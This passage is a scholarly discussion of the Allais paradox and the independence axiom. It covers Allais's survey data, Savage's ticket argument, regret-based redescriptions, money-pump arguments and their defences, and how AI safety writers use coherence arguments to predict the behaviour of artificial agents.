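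The rule ranks every gamble, and it respects stochastic dominance because a higher chance of reaching a step can only raise the score. It also satisfies continuity, since small changes in the probabilities make small changes in the score. But it violates independence. The rule ranks a 10/11 chance of 500, which scores about 1.65, above 100 for certain, which scores 1. Independence would then require it to rank B above A, but it does not.

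According to HET Website, Allais proposed that a gamble's value depends on the average and the variance of its utilities, and Hagen added a measure of how lopsided they are. The simplest version, average minus variance, gives D a score of −0.16, because D has an average value of 0.20 and a variance of 0.36. That ranks D below getting nothing for certain, even though D can never pay less than nothing. This violates dominance, which was part of Allais's definition of rationality, so he could not accept every rule that penalizes spread.

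### The survey of 1952

The chapter also contains the results that Allais had held back since 1952. He had posted a questionnaire to selected correspondents and given a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. All of them had training in probability. He had little time to work on the data until 1974, and even then he published only what he called selected findings, mostly proportions and averages.

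Mongin reviews the questionnaire results. Allais analysed 101 sets of answers, though the two groups he reports, of 53 and 49, add up to 102. On the main example, 46 per cent of the answers violated expected utility, a lower share than on the other counterexamples in the questionnaire. Allais discussed all the counterexamples in about a dozen lines of a note, because he had designed the questionnaire mainly to measure cardinal utility.

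In experiments by other researchers between 1968 and 1979, the share of violations ranged from 27 to 61 per cent, with most results between 27 and 42 per cent. Training in probability evidently did not stop people from choosing as Savage first had. But if these subjects' choices show what rationality permits, as Allais intended, then it also permits obeying expected utility, as more than half of them did in the main example. The survey supports his weak conclusion, that a rational person may break the axiom, but not the stronger one, that obeying it can be irrational.

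The survey has other problems. Allais followed no clear rule in choosing his subjects, the two groups answered different questions, and most of the questions bore little resemblance to real choices. The psychologist Ward Edwards had dismissed the questionnaire as unusable in 1954.

Allais drew a much broader conclusion from the data than the 46 per cent suggests. He said in his Nobel lecture that no index exists whose average could explain any subject's choices. For the subjects who did not violate the theory in the main example, this claim has to rest on their other answers. Allais had found that a person's utility curve changed with the kind of question he used to measure it. If the person maximizes expected utility, every question should reveal the same curve. Later researchers found the same thing as Allais many times, so it is better established than most of the survey's findings.

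He also said that every subject he analysed had a cardinal utility that one could measure without gambles, and that it took the same form from person to person for proportional changes in wealth. Bouyssou and Vansnick object that if utility curves drawn from gambles change with the question asked, curves drawn from statements about strength of preference may change too, and they knew of no study that had checked. They also cite Roman Krzysztofowicz, who reused some of Allais's data in 1983 and found that an exponential formula could often link a person's two curves, a possibility that Allais's 1979 argument had overlooked.

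### Moving the winning tickets

Allais answered Savage's ticket table directly, in four pages that take up a point Hagen had made in 1972. Savage had to choose which tickets win, and he put D's prize on tickets 2 to 11. Suppose that D pays on tickets 91 to 100 instead, and leave the other three gambles alone:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 90 | Tickets 91 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
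| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| D, moved | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

D still has ten winning tickets in a hundred, so every probability is the same as before. Savage's method is to strike out the tickets on which the options agree. Between A and B, that leaves only tickets 1 to 11, just as in Savage's table. Between C and the moved D, it also leaves tickets 91 to 100, because C wins on tickets 1 to 11 and D now wins on 91 to 100. The two problems no longer reduce to the same choice, so someone can prefer A to B and the moved D to C without violating P2.

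Mongin considers this a good reply and calls Savage's reasoning specious, because Savage had picked, whether on purpose or not, an arrangement that suited his argument. He thinks Samuelson did the same. In the coin toss for Rome or Oslo, for example, tails wins a car under both options. If the Oslo option instead gave the car on heads and the trip on tails, it would offer the same prizes with the same chances, but the two options would no longer share a result that one could ignore.

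The coin also suggests why the reply does not go very far. Hardly anyone would care which side of a fair coin wins the trip. In the same way, hardly anyone would care whether D's winning tickets are numbered 2 to 11 or 91 to 100. To treat the two versions of D as equally good is to accept probabilistic equivalence, and with it Savage can rebuild his argument:

1. Someone with Allais preferences prefers A to B, and prefers the moved D to C.
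2. The moved D and the original D give the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good.
3. The person must therefore prefer the original D to C.
4. In Savage's own table, preferring A to B and the original D to C violates P2.

Savage needs only one arrangement in which the conflict appears. If the arrangement makes no difference to the person's preferences, pointing out that the conflict is invisible in other arrangements does not help. The squared rule, for example, uses only probabilities, so it gives both versions of D a score of 0.02, and it violates P2 when the gambles are written out in Savage's table.

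Allais could not easily reject step 2, because he had described his gambles to Savage by their probabilities alone. If the numbers on the tickets matter, a 10 per cent chance of 500 million is not a complete description of a gamble, and his original question has no definite answer. Step 2 also follows from a common version of the dominance principle, adopted by Wakker (1996), which says that one gamble is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome. Each version of D meets that condition against the other, so they must be equally good. Wakker adds that with known probabilities and the usual continuity assumptions, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to independence, so Mongin's distinction between the two makes little difference to choices like Allais's.

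Experiments with explicit events also count against relying on the rearrangement. MacCrimmon's business people chose between investments whose returns depended on a numbered ball, arranged much like Savage's tickets. Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found frequent violations in a similar design in 1992. People in both studies violated P2 in the kind of arrangement that suits Savage's argument, so moving the winning tickets cannot excuse their choices.

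Hagen and Allais did establish that Savage's argument needs more than P2. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty*, a 1987 paper from Bell Labs, suggests shifting the dispute to the argument's two other assumptions, transitivity and probabilistic equivalence (which it calls the reduction principle). Someone who wants to keep both P2 and Allais preferences has to give up either transitivity or probabilistic equivalence.

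Regret could lead a person to do so. If one of D's winning tickets is drawn, a person who chose C still gets $500,000 in Savage's table but nothing in the rearranged one. Someone who dreads that regret might prefer the rearranged D to C, but C to the original D. If they also find the two versions of D equally good when comparing them directly, their preferences are circular; otherwise, they have rejected probabilistic equivalence.

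Allais could take neither way out, because he counted a consistent ordering and the use of objective probabilities among the requirements of rationality. He therefore had to deny P2 itself and explain why tickets that pay the same under both options should matter. According to Mongin, Allais never mentions the complementarity of chances in the 1979 texts, though it had been his most direct explanation. Spread can serve as the explanation instead. A single losing ticket stands out from everything else in the draw when tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000, but is one of many when they pay nothing.

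## Later replies: redescribed outcomes and choices made in sequence

A person can also hold Allais preferences without breaking any axiom if regret counts as part of the outcome. Someone who picks B and wins nothing gave up a certain 100 million and may regret it for years, whereas someone who picks D and wins nothing lost a gamble that was always likely to fail. If these are two different outcomes, B and D no longer share the same "nothing", and the contradiction disappears.

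### When winning nothing is not one outcome

Suppose winning nothing ordinarily has utility 0, winning 100 has utility 0.9 and winning 500 has utility 1. D then has an expected utility of 0.100 and C has 0.099, while B would have 0.901 and A 0.900. But if winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune has utility −0.2, B's expected utility falls to 0.899. The person then prefers A to B and D to C, as in Allais's example, while still maximizing expected utility.

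Redescribing outcomes can make any choices fit the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable. If an outcome can include any feeling and any piece of history, nobody can ever violate independence, and the axiom cannot show that a choice is irrational.

John Broome accepts redescription but counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the pain of losing a guaranteed fortune is a good reason to avoid B, then winning nothing after giving up that fortune is a different outcome from winning nothing when no fortune was guaranteed, and Allais preferences break no axiom. Otherwise, the person has no excuse for them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) adopts a similar rule, under which outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference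 between them.

A rule like this gives the axiom some content again, but most of the argument is now about the rule. Allais and Savage would have to settle whether a prudent person may reasonably mind losing a certain fortune more than losing a long shot, which is close to their original disagreement.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, reject the strategy even with such restrictions. Once winning nothing in B counts as a special outcome, preferring A to B implies nothing about C and D, so the theory permits Allais preferences without explaining them. Mongin and Baccelli also object that the redescription is selective. Disappointment comes from comparing a result with the others the same gamble could have given, so someone prone to it should also feel some on winning 100 from B instead of 500, and on losing with C or D.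 Their last argument uses the two-stage versions of B and D, which give the person an 11 per cent chance of playing L, the lottery that pays 500 with chance 10/11. Someone who plays L and loses has just missed 500 in either case, and they see no reason why this should hurt more in B. "Bygones are bygones", they write, so the other 89 chances in 100 no longer matter.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give a formal version based on regret. They define an outcome as the chosen option together with what every available option would have paid. They show that a person who cares about regret can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, when the axioms are applied to these enlarged outcomes. Their example is Kahneman and Tversky's variant of Allais's problem, in which most people prefer $3,000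 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. A penalty for regret that grows steeply with the amount missed produces both preferences.

Koch and colleagues must add another axiom to recover standard utility, one that makes the results of unchosen options irrelevant. This partly answers the charge of emptiness, because the disputed claim is now a separate axiom that people can accept or reject.

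However, their example assumes that chance settles the two gambles independently, whereas in Savage's table one ticket determines the result of every gamble. Ticket 1 pays nothing under B and D, and would have paid the same prize under A and C, so the regret is the same in both choices. Their formula then allows A with C, or B with D, but not Allais preferences. Since MacCrimmon's business people violated the axiom in this kind of arrangement, such regret cannot explain their choices, though self-reproach for having given up a certainty still might.

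A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* proposed removing all these feelings with a test in which the prize goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result. Anyone who still prefers A to B and D to C is not trying to avoid disappointment. Another reader said they would still choose that way, but no one in the discussion knew of an experiment that had tested this. Allais's own explanation does not depend on these feelings, because his prudent man values security before the draw, whatever he might feel afterwards.

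### Before and after the draw

The other line of reply concerns choices made in sequence, where chance acts in stages and the person can choose again in between. It goes back to Samuelson's argument for independence at the Paris conference. Suppose someone prefers P to Q, and must choose between a mixture of P with R and the same mixture of Q with R. The choice makes no difference if chance selects R, and otherwise the person faces P against Q and already prefers P. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains the argument with a coin. You have to say before the flip which prize you want if it lands heads, and it seems rational to name the prize you would choose after seeing heads.

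According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant who pointed out that this argument introduces time. He developed the point in his 1953 article, where he wrote that reasoning after the draw "eliminates an essential component", namely the way the chances combine. In his view, R may complement P better than it complements Q, or the reverse, but only before the draw.

This is a fair answer to Samuelson, who had assumed that the two points of view must agree. But it means a person with Allais preferences may want one thing before the draw and another after it, and a trader can charge them each time they switch.

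For example, the rule that squares each chance scores A at 1 and B at 0.9901. Suppose an agent who follows this rule holds B in its two-stage form, which gives L if an event of probability 0.11 occurs and 100 if it does not. A trader offers A in exchange for B and a small fee, and the agent accepts. If the event then occurs, the agent holds a certain 100, which scores 1. L scores about 1.65, so the agent pays another small fee to swap the 100 for L.

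| What happens | If the agent had kept B | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.11 event occurs | L | L, less two fees |
| It does not occur | 100 | 100, less one fee |

The agent ends up with B again, minus the fees, and is worse off whatever happens. An expected utility maximizer avoids this because, if they prefer L to 100 after the event, they also prefer B to A before it.

### Three ways out of the pump

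An agent who knows the trader's whole scheme can foresee the second trade. Paying for A would really mean paying for B, so the agent declines the first offer and loses nothing. Gustafsson accepts this defence. He counts a scheme as a money pump only if it works on an agent who knows the whole decision problem in advance, and he designs pumps that work on agents who reason backwards from their last choice.

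His design is easy to adapt to the squared rule. The agent starts with A and knows that, if the 0.11 event occurs, it can swap the 100 million for L for free. The agent expects to accept the swap, so holding A now amounts to holding B, which scores 0.9901. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the swap for a fee. The agent will pay up to 0.0099 on the value scale, almost 1 per cent of the value of the 100 million. Yet the agent could have kept A without paying by declining both offers.

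One can object that the payment is sensible, since the agent cannot stop their later self from swapping. Gustafsson agrees that it can be rational given the agent's preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences that made it necessary. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that foresight protects people who violate independence. It now includes a correction, added after the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that these people can still pay for something they could have had for free.

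Edward McClennen proposed a different defence in 1990, called resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence and sticks to it. Here the plan is to keep A and refuse the swap, so there is no reason to pay the trader. Gustafsson replies, in Thornley's summary, that when the time comes to refuse, a resolute agent either still prefers L and is acting against their own preferences, or no longer prefers L and has changed their preferences, which does not defend the ones they had. The essay's answer is that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these never change.

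Machina had proposed something like this in 1989, letting risks that a person has already borne count in later choices. After the 0.11 event, his agent still counts the 89 chances in a hundred that did not come up, rather than evaluating 100 and L as new gambles. The comparison therefore remains 1 against 0.9901, and the agent keeps the 100. If those 89 chances would have paid nothing, the comparison would be 0.0121 against 0.02, and the agent would take L. The agent does not change their mind in either case, so the trader earns nothing. Mongin suggests, admittedly with some generosity, that Allais's 1953 remark is a forerunner of this argument.

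Machina illustrated the idea with a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. Her son loses the toss and asks for another toss, because his mother prefers tossing to giving the treat to his sister. She refuses because he has had his chance. Few people would call her inconsistent. But the past toss matters to her because it was fair to both children, and it is less obvious why a lone gambler should care about prizes they can no longer win.

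Machina's defence implies that two people with the same wealth and the same prospects may have to choose differently because of something that might have happened to them earlier. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Mongin and Baccelli, who reject expected utility as a universal requirement of rationality, relied on much the same idea when they wrote that bygones are bygones. The idea helps them argue against redescribing outcomes, but a defender of Allais preferences who accepts it has to give up Machina's reply to the money pump.

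Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem explains why agents who violate independence have so few options. As *On The Independence Axiom* describes it, agents must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and judge each choice only by what is still possible, a condition called separability. The foresighted agent gives up the best plan to keep separability, while McClennen and Machina reject separability so that agents can carry out that plan.

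Even granting separability, it is easier to show that Allais preferences are exploitable than to establish the whole axiom. Gustafsson says that fairly weak assumptions are enough to argue against Allais preferences. But *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* concedes that notably stronger assumptions are needed to establish the versions of independence that yield expected utility.

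### Buchak's defence

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that allows a rational person to give extra weight to worse outcomes. The squared rule is one instance of it. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) recalls using that rule, with the same values for the prizes, to reproduce Allais preferences.

The philosopher James Joyce attacked the theory with the case of Jacob, who applies the squared rule to dollars. One bookmaker offers to sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with chance 0.3, and another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. On its own the bet is worth 0.3², or 9 cents, to Jacob, so he does not buy it. He would want at least 51 cents to take on the risk of paying out, so he does not sell it either, and he passes up the certain gain of 40 cents from accepting both offers.

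Buchak replies that Jacob makes this mistake only if he treats each offer as the last he will get. If he knows both are coming, he can see that accepting both is the best plan, and he carries it out. If he does not know, he has done nothing irrational by his own standards. Jacob can follow the plan because, once he owns the bet, he wants to sell it. In the pump with A and L, the agent stops preferring the best plan halfway through, and needs McClennen's resolve or Machina's way of counting past risks to carry it out. Buchak's answer to Joyce therefore does not remove the need to reject separability.

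Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different problem, which also affects Allais's appeal to security. Money is not valuable for its own sake, and someone who receives a million dollars still faces many possible lives, some of them bad. They therefore replaced each prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible values. When the spread was 0.2 or more, on a scale where the prizes are centred on 0, 1 and 2, raising the chances to a power no longer produced Allais preferences, whatever the power. Buchak answers that large fortunes should have a lopsided spread, very likely good but with a small chance of being bad, and that this restores the preferences in more cases. She adds that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value. She is probably right about the experiment, but if people do this, Allais's example is a less useful guide to choices where no outcome is secure.

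### Coherence arguments about artificial agents

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the dangers of AI, built one from a variant of Allais's example. Most people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $27,000 to a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. Multiplying each chance of winning in the first pair by 0.34 gives the second pair.

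At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch decides the prize at five past twelve. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon the player faces the second pair of gambles and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the game continues after the roll, the player faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

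This pump works only against a short-sighted player, because someone who expected to move the switch back would not pay the first penny. Gustafsson's method repairs this. The switch starts at B, and before noon the player can pay a penny to lock it there. A player who expects to be tempted by the certain $24,000 will pay, although leaving the switch alone would have cost nothing.

Thornley (2023) writes in *There are no coherence theorems* that people in AI safety had been discussing coherence arguments for about fifteen years. They often cited theorems supposed to show that an agent who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue strategies that are worse than others available to it. He argues that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern exploitation, and money-pump arguments, which do, depend on substantive assumptions that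 one can reject.

Thornley also points out that philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires an axiom, while AI safety researchers use them to argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The second conclusion needs more support, because even if Gustafsson is right that rational agents respect separability, training might not produce agents that do.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because we should expect it to avoid exploitation and an agent has to act this way to do so. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks we can learn something about how to model such systems from the way it fails.

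With its hidden steps written out, a coherence argument of this kind looks like this:

1. Advanced artificial agents will not pay for things they could have had for free.
2. To be safe from doing so in every sequence of choices, an agent must satisfy ordering, continuity and independence.
3. An agent that satisfies these three conditions ranks gambles by expected utility.

Allais's case does not touch the first step, which is a prediction about technology, or the third, which is the theorem. It disputes the second, and only the part about independence, since Allais himself thought that a rational person must have a consistent ordering. More exactly, it disputes the separability on which that part rests. Someone who thinks, as Allais did in 1953, that reasoning after the draw leaves out something essential has no reason to accept that an agent must ignore possibilities once they have passed.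 (Continuity is a weak point too, since Gustafsson finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument" for it.)

Some researchers on artificial agents also doubt this premise. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of such agents. He objects that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that, once you observe something, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". The alternative he has in mind is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses one policy for all the observations it might make and then follows it. Such an agent could adopt the policy of keeping A and refusing the swap for L, so no trader could charge it for changing its mind.

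People find it hard to stick to a plan, but a machine can execute a stored policy, so building a resolute agent may be easier than becoming one. This does not answer Gustafsson's dilemma about whether the agent is acting against its own preferences. One critic of the essay similarly argues that an agent that refuses L after the 0.11 event is turning down something it would choose if it faced the same options for the first time. The critic sees little difference between that and the waste for which people condemn money pumps.

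The dispute may also matter less in practice than in principle. Stuart Armstrong argued on LessWrong in 2009 that an agent without the independence axiom will still come close to maximizing expected utility if it faces many independent gambles whose results add up and none is too widely spread. Good and bad luck then largely cancel out, leaving little spread for the agent to dislike. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that results often multiply instead, as when an investor stakes a share of their wealth each time. Armstrong's argument also doesn't cover a single gamble large enough to outweigh all the others, such as Allais's example, in which a fortune is at stake once in a lifetime.
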